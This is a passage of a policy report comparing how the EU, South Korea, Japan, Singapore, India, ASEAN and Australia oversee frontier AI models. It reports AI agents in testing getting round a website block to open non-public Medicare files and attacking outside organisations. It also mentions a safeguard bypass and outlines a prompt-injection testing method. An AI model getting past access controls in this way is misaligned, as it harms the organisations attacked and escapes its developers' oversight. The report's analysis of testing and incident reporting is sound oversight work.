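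The next step is an order under Article 93. The Commission can tell a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office's authority therefore depends partly on whether it, or somebody working for it, can test the model well.

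The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, misleads it, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum is €15 million, about four and a half months' revenue. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, it is €900 million, about eleven days' revenue.

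A fine therefore threatens a small developer much more than a large one, even though the large one is more likely to be running a frontier model. Losing the EU market could cost the large company more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance would hurt more than a one-off penalty.

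### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

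The AI Office sent one set of requests for information about safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish those summaries had applied for a year, although some of the companies may have had only older models, for which the deadline has not passed. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48, so the requests did not go only to American companies.

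In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU had probably not yet opened a formal investigation. A month later Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that information requests always come first and that a formal investigation could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

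By then all the companies had answered the August questions, and on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific ones. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine under these rules.

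Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and fines for late reporting won't help much in those cases. Better monitoring inside the company would help, so the November question about it is perhaps the most useful one on the list.

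The AI Office can also get information from inside the industry. Employees and contractors can use a secure inbox to report a developer and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. Members of the public can't use the AI Office's general complaints tool to report breaches of the GPAI duties.

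### When a model escapes from a test

The summer's attacks happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

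In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The wording of the exclusion supports the critics, since a company whose agent escapes from a laboratory hasn't offered that agent to anybody. But the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a company over the internet has left the laboratory, whatever its developer intended. The Commission can also point to the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and which covers risks throughout a model's life. It has less to rely on against a developer that hasn't signed the Code or doesn't sell in Europe.

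The companies have answered the questions anyway, so the dispute has not yet hindered the AI Office much. It would matter if the Commission fined one of them over the attacks, because the company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

### Skill and authority

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. That is more than the technical staff of Britain's institute, but it includes lawyers, economists and policy officers. The office also has more to do, because besides GPAI models it oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Benifei says the staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks.

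Outside specialists make up part of the shortfall. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a systemic risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment, chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for contracts to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The contracts were worth about €9 million in total, less than a seventh of what Britain's institute gets in a year.

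The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It gave no details of the plan when asked. Until these environments work, the AI Office will rely heavily on outside experts and on what developers say about their own tests. Its present staff can ask good questions, but on the available evidence the office's technical skill doesn't yet match its legal authority. It would need its own test results to contradict a developer's answer about a dangerous capability and defend that position in court.

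National authorities don't fill this gap, because the Act has them supervise other AI systems and leaves GPAI models to the Commission. France has had a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, since early 2025. It links existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria, and has no regulatory powers of its own. Germany's main source of expertise on the cyber risks is its information security office, the BSI. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, considers the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

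### Waiting for Mythos

In 2026, European security agencies wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview more than any other model. Anthropic announced it in April and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and patch flaws in their software before attackers did. Britain's institute tested it that month. Plattner said in ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* that the BSI had not been able to test it, though its staff had learned something about how it worked by talking to the developers.

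The Commission lobbied for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and in late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission welcomed only "potential future access", although Mint headlined its report *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic had told the Commission that the company needed the US government's permission. The EU got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber sooner, in May.

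In mid-June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic then restricted access for all users, including Americans. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview version while ENISA was cut off. ENISA probably lost an offer of access rather than existing access, since negotiations were still under way.

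The department lifted the controls about three weeks later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, coordinate its release procedures with the US government and report malicious activity to federal officials, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). European customers regained service, but ENISA had to wait until September for access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission then confirmed ENISA was testing Mythos 5, after months of argument over the type and scope of its access. The access agreement didn't cover the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

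ENISA is the only EU authority whose access the Commission has confirmed, and it received a successor to the model that Britain had tested five months earlier. The Commission negotiated this access rather than demanding it under the AI Act. Its enforcement powers under the Act, including the power to fine a developer for refusing an evaluation, had begun in August, less than six weeks before ENISA gained access. That may have made Anthropic more willing to grant access. But the US had also eased its restrictions by then, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement", so it's hard to know how much the law contributed.

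An EU official told the news agency AFP that the same problem could arise again. Neither Article 92 nor a British statute would lift a US export ban.

### One model or several versions

How much the Act protects people outside Europe depends on whether developers will change the model itself or only the paperwork for each market, which Schwab and colleagues describe as disputed. Christoph, writing in 2026, expects mostly the paperwork to differ, unlike under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data to comply with the GDPR, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, building the model is the expensive part, so keeping two sets of documents costs little.

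Iradukunda (2025) replies, in effect, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, which makes the Code the worldwide standard for every company that has signed it.

The two are closer on frontier models than this suggests. Christoph accepts that reducing these models' risks may require changing the models themselves, and that the EU could then influence practice if it set its requirements early enough. Whether people outside the EU benefit depends on the measure. When a developer trains a model to refuse help with weapons, or guards its weights against theft, they benefit as much as people inside the EU. A risk assessment filed in Brussels helps them only if the work behind it led the developer to fix something. Filters that run alongside the model may not protect them, because a company could in principle set the filters differently for each country. OpenAI could already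 switch off GPT-6 Astra's cyber filters for British testers.

On balance, Iradukunda seems right about the measures that matter most for catastrophic risks, and Christoph seems right about most of the others. But both wrote before the AI Office first used its powers, so neither could cite a case of a developer changing a model because the Commission told it to.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a critic of the Act, accepts part of Iradukunda's argument. He calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool and agrees that companies can't feasibly develop wholly separate products for Europe. A rule about market entry can therefore change how they develop a model. But he doubts that the Commission will enforce such a rule once it seriously burdens developers, because they can ask the US government to intervene. He also questions whether the transparency the EU has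 gained goes far enough beyond California's law to justify the effort.

### Enforcing the law against American companies

Some evidence from Brussels supports him. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, given how much Europe depends on their technology. President Trump firmly opposes regulating the sector, and the June export ban showed Europeans what losing access would mean. At a technology conference in Paris, the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that this "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and other sciences. Removing a frontier model from the market would have much the same effect on Europe's own researchers, even if the Commission did it.

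Yet the Commission has kept penalising American companies under its other digital laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat their competitors, and by September Google had changed how it displays search results. This suggests that pressure from Washington doesn't make enforcement impossible. A case about AI would be harder, though, because the AI Office would have to prove that a model is dangerous when the developer understands the model better than the Office does.

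In November, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders in an open letter to support full enforcement. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Verification seems the more urgent request, since the Commission would struggle to justify the penalties without a way to check those claims.

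Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November US midterm elections, and EU leaders hope this will make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time. Leicht had already argued that even a Democratic administration would have little enthusiasm for Europeans regulating American AI companies.

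## South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and ASEAN: four national designs and a regional network

South Korea and the EU are the only places where Schwab and colleagues found a law in force that requires developers across the whole economy to assess the risks of their models. Japan, Singapore and India have chosen not to pass such a law. Japan's government sets conditions for the AI it buys and expects companies to follow its guidance, Singapore publishes tests that anyone can run, and India leaves most rules to the regulators of each industry. All four countries have a state-backed AI safety institute, but none of the institutes can force a developer to change a model.

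### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took full effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the earliest fully implemented horizontal AI law, one that sets common rules across many industries. Lawmakers wrote it by combining nineteen bills. The chairman of the committee that cleared the final text wanted to pass it "with the passenger doors open" and said amendments could deal with whatever was unfinished.

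South Korea's AI Framework Act requires companies to tell users when a product runs on generative AI and to label what it produces. Companies have further duties for high-impact AI, which is limited to ten fields, including energy, hiring and loan screening, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that the Act has no list of banned practices like the EU's and sets lower fines than the EU does.

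Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with an amount of computing above a set threshold. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. It must send the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT.

A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and equal to California's. According to Park, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission can add a smaller model to the EU's strictest class, but Korean officials have no such power under Article 32.

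This matters because a strong model can need little computing power. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about a thirtieth of the Korean threshold. Park writes that no Korean model reaches the threshold and that only a few American ones probably do. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calls such forecasts speculative. If those estimates are right, the duty applied only to foreign companies when he wrote in 2026. That spares domestic companies such as Naver and Kakao, but it also gives the US government an obvious reason to complain.

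A company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- a total turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in the previous year
- an AI-related turnover of at least 10 billion won (about $6.7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
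- an earlier fine under the Act.

The representative deals with the government on the foreign company's behalf, according to CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Its tasks include submitting the results that Article 32 requires. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. The ministry therefore has someone in the country to question, though the model and the people who understand it may be abroad.

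### What Article 30 requires

Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act supports voluntary checks of AI systems. Schwab and colleagues at one point count it as a duty on developers to evaluate their models, but their abstract rightly leaves South Korea out. The article's official English title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an article-by-article summary published in Vietnam by the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, the minister may issue guidelines, pay for research and equipment, and help train specialists for these checks. Providers of high-impact AI must "make efforts" to have a system verified or certified before they offer it, and state agencies must give priority to considering products that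 have passed.

A company can make an effort to get a certificate and still launch without one. The provision also applies to high-impact AI, which the Act defines by its use, so it doesn't cover a frontier model just because it is powerful. The summary doesn't list a missing certificate among the grounds for a fine. It may miss a nuance of the Korean wording, but the official title and the penalties both suggest a programme of support.

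Article 32 comes closer to requiring evaluation, since a developer can hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it. But the article doesn't prescribe any test, require an outside evaluator or define what result would be unacceptable. The ministry sets the methods by public notice and could require more there. Schwab and colleagues add that the Korean rules don't name biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic danger, so a developer has more freedom than in the EU to decide which risks to look for.

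In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, which represents American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the South Korean government not to require external certification or verification in the detailed rules. Park says Seoul weighed the industry's views carefully because of South Korea's alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology. Britain and the EU have felt the same dependence when asking for access to models, but in South Korea it had an effect earlier, while officials were writing the rules.

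### Small fines and a year of grace

The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises, and order it to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can also fine a company for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order, according to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's summary. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, lists refusing an inspection as another ground for a fine. A developer that neglects Article 32 would therefore get an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order.

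The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. For the company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is less than half a minute's revenue, compared with about eleven days' revenue for the maximum fine in the EU. An order to suspend a service could cost a developer far more, but only if the developer obeys it, and the fine for disobeying is the same 30 million won. Most large companies would probably comply anyway, because they have Korean customers and other business with the government to protect.

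The ministry has also promised a one-year grace period, until January 2027, in which it won't impose fines and will investigate only significant matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. A bill to postpone enforcement for three years had failed. South Korea's safety duty was already law when AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, but the grace period gives almost no evidence of how firmly the ministry will enforce it. Article 32 also sets no deadline for reporting a particular accident to the ministry, while the EU's Code gives developers as little as two days.

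The Act has critics on several sides. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) to its broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" and wants the National Assembly to narrow the Act. Korean civic groups complained in January 2026 that it neglects citizens' safety and human rights. Park thinks the ministry made things worse when it tried to lighten the burden through detailed rules. In his example, a company uses an AI tool to choose whom to hire, and the ministry reads the Act as requiring the tool's developer to protect the company as the "user", but not the job applicant.

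Park led the drafting of a proposal to amend the Act, so he isn't neutral, but his example is hard to rebut. The president's council on AI strategy has since called for amendments to fix the Act's structural flaws, so the duties and who they protect may change before the ministry has fined anyone.

### The Korean institute

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Act passed. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, hosts it, and the original plan was for about 30 staff. Article 12 of the Act now gives the institute a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks. Its listed tasks include analysing risks, studying ways to evaluate safety, developing technical standards and working with institutes abroad, but none entitles it to receive a model from a developer.

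The institute may instead have influence by helping to write guidance and interpret developers' results. The ministry assigned it the guideline on ensuring AI safety, so its researchers help decide what a developer should do to meet the duty in Article 32. The ministry would then receive the developer's results and could ask the institute to interpret them. This is a sensible division of labour, much like the one British MPs want. But the institute would mostly be reading the developer's account of its own tests, and would need access to the model to check it. The institute's experience with other countries' models has come largely from joint exercises with partner institutes.

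### Japan's purchasing rules

Japan passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote research and use. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that depends on guidance and cooperation rather than penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which should cooperate, but the law sets no fine for those that don't.

The firmest requirements are in the 2026 *Guideline for Government Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI*, which officials apply through check sheets when they buy a system. If a ministry wants an assistant to summarise letters from the public, for example, the supplier must show that the assistant meets the requirements on the sheet, including those on testing. Further checks follow before release and after any major update to the underlying model.

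The repeat check is the most useful part for frontier AI, because an assistant that passed in spring may behave differently in autumn if its American developer has replaced the model, even if the Japanese supplier hasn't changed its own software. Many technology procurement rules assume that a product stays the same after delivery. The repeat check gives the buyer a reason to check the assistant again, provided that someone tells the buyer the model has changed.

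Schwab and colleagues call these requirements mandatory in form, but they bind only companies that sell to the government. A ministry will often buy through a Japanese contractor, which may know little about how the frontier model was trained. The contractor can pass the ministry's questions to the developer, but the developer will answer them only if it values the sale. Each ministry's chief AI officer reports within the government and has no power over the developer. If the answers are poor, the ministry can refuse to buy, but companies and households elsewhere in Japan can still use the model.

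### Why companies follow guidance

A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat guidance as an order, and gave the example of screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds. The government's guidance named no company, but everybody in the industry understood whom the government meant.

Companies have practical reasons to follow a ministry's guidance. The ministry may also award licences, contracts and subsidies, and its officials will deal with the same companies for years. Japanese law forbids officials to punish a company for declining to follow guidance, but a company that later lost a contract would struggle to prove that its refusal was the cause, so it may comply to avoid the risk. Customers can add to the pressure if they treat the guidance as a minimum standard for suppliers.

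These reasons apply less to a frontier developer in San Francisco. It may want Japanese government contracts, but it doesn't depend on a Tokyo ministry for its licences or its standing at home. The claim about obedience comes from a single expert, and the example concerns telecommunications, an industry that governments license and watch closely. This is good evidence of the government's influence over Japanese companies, but it gives little reason to think that influence extends to the companies building frontier models.

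A developer that follows Japan's guidance in full might still tell the government little. Schwab and colleagues list Japan among the countries whose risk assessment provisions do not require the assessor to share its findings with a named authority. The developer could find a serious risk and keep the report to itself.

### The Japanese institute

Japan established its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, hosts it, and several ministries take part. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from around the end of 2024, describes the institute as a hub that surveys the field, studies evaluation methods and develops standards. In its first year, the institute published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming.

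Many of the Japanese institute's members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. Akiko Murakami, its executive director, has presented this as a strength because it brings in people who know how companies currently build and use AI. Britain's institute gets similar knowledge by hiring from developers. The Japanese arrangement costs less and may suit an institute that mainly writes guidance, but it gives evaluators a conflict of interest when they test systems made by their other employer or its competitors. Murakami has also said that AI changes too quickly for ordinary performance targets, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the institute achieves.

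Japan has led some of the International Network's joint tests, but it has nothing like Britain's record of testing unreleased models on its own and publishing the results. Its institute can't compel developers to supply such models.

### Singapore's published tests

Singapore has about six million people, so threatening to close its market wouldn't put much pressure on a frontier developer. It has instead tried to make itself useful by writing tests that companies and other governments can adopt. The best known are in AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools that the government launched in 2022. Companies use it to examine their own AI systems by documenting how they built and manage them and by running technical tests.

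AI Verify began with older kinds of AI, and Singapore has since extended the work to generative models. In 2026 it published a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Schwab and colleagues say the kit, AI Verify and two related guidelines together cover red teaming, safety testing and resistance to several kinds of attack, including prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model will read, hoping it will follow them instead of its owner's rules.

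Imagine a bank that has built a customer assistant on a frontier model. A simple test for prompt injection could go like this:

1. The testers decide what counts as a failure, such as the assistant revealing another customer's balance.
2. They fill a copy of the bank's system with invented customers, so that a failure harms nobody.
3. They write 200 attacks. Some are typed directly into the chat, and others are hidden in documents that the assistant has to read.
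4. They run every attack through the whole application, with its filters and its links to the customer records, and count the failures.
5. The bank fixes what it can, and the testers repeat the attacks along with some new ones.

Even if all 200 attacks fail, the bank can't conclude that every future attack will fail. The true success rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, because at that rate, 200 attacks in a row would still all fail about one time in twenty. Out of 10,000 similar attacks on the assistant, up to 150 might succeed. Real attackers will also change their methods when the first ones fail, and a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't cover that.

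The test is worth running because it covers what the bank controls. If the assistant leaks data, the bank can restrict the records the assistant sees, add a filter or choose another model. The test requires no special access or permission from the developer. But it covers only one application, and it can't show whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. To find that out, institutes need specialists and often a version of the model with its safeguards off.

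Singapore has given those dangers some attention. Its 2025 version of AI Verify is the only document outside the EU in which Schwab and colleagues found a provision for assessing, before release, whether a model helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Like the rest of the framework, the provision is voluntary, and developers decide whether to run the test and what result to accept.

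### Voluntary methods and firm promises

Singapore promised in its 2023 national strategy that the government itself would test frontier models. Schwab and colleagues regard this as the only firm commitment in Singapore's documents on evaluation. A 2024 framework proposes mandatory basic safety tests and, eventually, a scheme to accredit testers. Neither proposal obliges frontier developers to do anything yet. Singapore does have strict rules in narrower areas. For example, it bans certain manipulated images of election candidates, and the official in charge of the election helps enforce the ban.

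Singapore created its AI Safety Institute in 2024 by giving a new role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre's S$50 million grant began in October 2022, before it took on this role, so the sum isn't a budget for testing frontier models. At the end of 2024, Digital Watch thought there was too little public information to assess the institute's work. Singapore has since helped lead the International Network's joint tests.

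A small country can organize useful tests of AI models with only ordinary access to them. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural biases in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. They found stereotypes in the answers to prompts in both English and their own languages. A laboratory in London or California would have more trouble writing such prompts and noticing when an answer was offensive in Thai or Vietnamese.

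The argument for Singapore's approach is that a good published test can spread without a treaty. A bank in Jakarta can use it immediately, and a government that later passes an AI law can require it. The weakness is that testing is voluntary, and developers with the most to hide have little reason to take part. Singapore can improve how its neighbours examine AI products, but it would have to rely on another jurisdiction's market or laws to make a reluctant developer take the test.

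### India's guidelines and research centres

India could threaten to close a far larger market, with more than 1.4 billion people, but has chosen not to. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 propose to govern "the applications of AI by empowering the relevant sectoral regulators", as Park quotes them. They conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law, given its current assessment of the risks, because existing laws on technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many harms.

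The guidelines do address some frontier risks. They recommend that a human approve critical actions that an AI system would otherwise take by itself. They also recommend testing whether people can keep control of a system, which almost no other country in the survey does. India's cybersecurity agency has issued advice on attackers who use AI to exploit software flaws. In finance, a committee on AI has recommended red teaming and independent audits, but Schwab and colleagues note that its report remains a proposal.

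A sector regulator can act on such advice where it already has power over the user. India's central bank, for example, could tell banks to keep a person in charge of large payments. But if the same weakness appeared in banks, hospitals and power stations, each regulator might see part of the problem, and none would have authority over the developer that could fix it.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is meant to give these regulators shared technical advice. The government announced it in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, with a small centre that coordinates work at universities and other research bodies. This design uses existing expertise and spares India the cost of a large new laboratory. But it may make testing a frontier model slow if a developer offers access for a few days and the specialists work at different universities.

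The budget also suggests modest ambitions. When the government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it allotted 204.6 million rupees (about $2.4 million) over five years to safe and trusted AI, about 0.2 percent of the programme's budget. The institute may get funds from elsewhere, but Britain's institute spends more than this every two weeks. The first research projects covered subjects such as bias, deepfakes and ways to make a model forget data. This work is useful to Indian users but quite different from testing whether an unreleased model can break into a computer network.

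### What the New Delhi summit agreed

India's priorities also showed when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including China, the United States and Britain. The latter two had not endorsed the declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier.

The voluntary declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI through skills, affordable computing, scientific cooperation and applications that countries can copy from one another. Governments also supported a shared collection of tools and methods for making AI trustworthy. Separately, a group of developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve evaluation in more languages and cultural settings.

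Better testing across languages would improve safety as well as access, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in a language its developer tested less. Usage data could help governments see which industries depend on which models. The summit's organisers can fairly claim to have given many countries more of what they had asked for than earlier summits did.

The governments at the summit agreed on much less about frontier safety. They didn't set a capability level at which a developer should stop, promise independent testers access before release or require companies to report incidents. The developers' promises about usage and languages don't address these matters either. Perhaps the United States wouldn't have signed if the declaration had contained binding duties. If so, we can infer little from the broad support about what the signatories would accept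 in a text that placed burdens on frontier developers.

### ASEAN's safety network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven member states and nearly 700 million people, a larger population than the EU's. Its leaders backed an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had promoted the idea and offered to host a secretariat. At the end of 2025 the network was an agreement to cooperate and had no laboratory. The leaders' decision gave it no power to obtain a model, question a developer or overrule a member government.

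ASEAN's members start from very different positions. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in Digital Watch's list of those that formed the International Network. Vietnam has gone furthest in legislation. According to Park, it passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced the AI provisions of another law only a few months old. Malaysia has a national AI office, while some poorer members are still building basic digital services. Laos might be unable to supervise a common rule that Singapore would find easy.

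ASEAN already has a shared, voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. Singapore led its launch in 2024, and it mainly helps organisations that use or build AI do so responsibly. Unlike the guide, a safety network that tested models itself would need a secretariat with evaluators and a computing budget, and its members would have to agree on who pays and who receives the results. Results about a cyber weakness would be especially sensitive, because governments in the region don't all trust one another with such information.

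The network lacks the EU's bargaining power despite the region's large population. ASEAN has no equivalent of the European Commission that could remove a model from every national market, and it normally acts by consensus, so one reluctant government can delay the others. Its members have also had little part in writing binding rules elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues note that no Southeast Asian country was among the non-European states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first international treaty on AI.

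The network could still do valuable work without those powers. Members could build shared tests in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other languages, and warn one another when a model fails in a product that several countries use. Singapore could supply much of the testing method and train evaluators from neighbouring countries. But a network that relied on Singapore's staff and software would add little capacity of its own, so the size of the secretariat's budget and who contributes to it will matter more than the wording of its founding text.

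## Australia and Canada: safety institutes without a duty on developers to report

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent visited a website where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the agent was blocked from some information on the site, it got round the block and opened files that were not public.

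OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a chronology based on emails and text messages tabled in Parliament. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later.

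On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in to apologise and told the inquiry, "Our response here was not good enough."

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Ministers called the impact minor. Services Australia checked its logs against the company's account, but the government hasn't published the findings of its review, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

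Accounts of the agents' other visits differ. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, first said that contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The tabled documents describe the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, before it turned to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Some of that data was non-public, though it isn't clear how much came from outside the Medicare portal.

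It is also unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that the conduct was legal.

### Where the 83 days went

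The email came 83 days after the breach, or 84 if the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. Another nine days passed before the news reached the people in government whose job is AI safety.

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | at most 54 days | Better monitoring of test runs |
| From the record to the email | at least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
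| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 days | A set place to send reports |

The first two lengths are limits because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, and it may have known earlier.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained the 29 days by saying that the company wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone, and that its staff saw a technical problem to raise with technical people. OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Marles met Altman in September, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics.

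A reporting duty could have shortened this second period. The EU Code requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days of discovery, so under it OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. But Australia would still have waited 59 days after the breach for a report. Even if OpenAI had been required to report on the day of discovery, the wait would have been up to 54 days.

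Only monitoring could have shortened the first period. Kwon said OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this let the company tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that the law should require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

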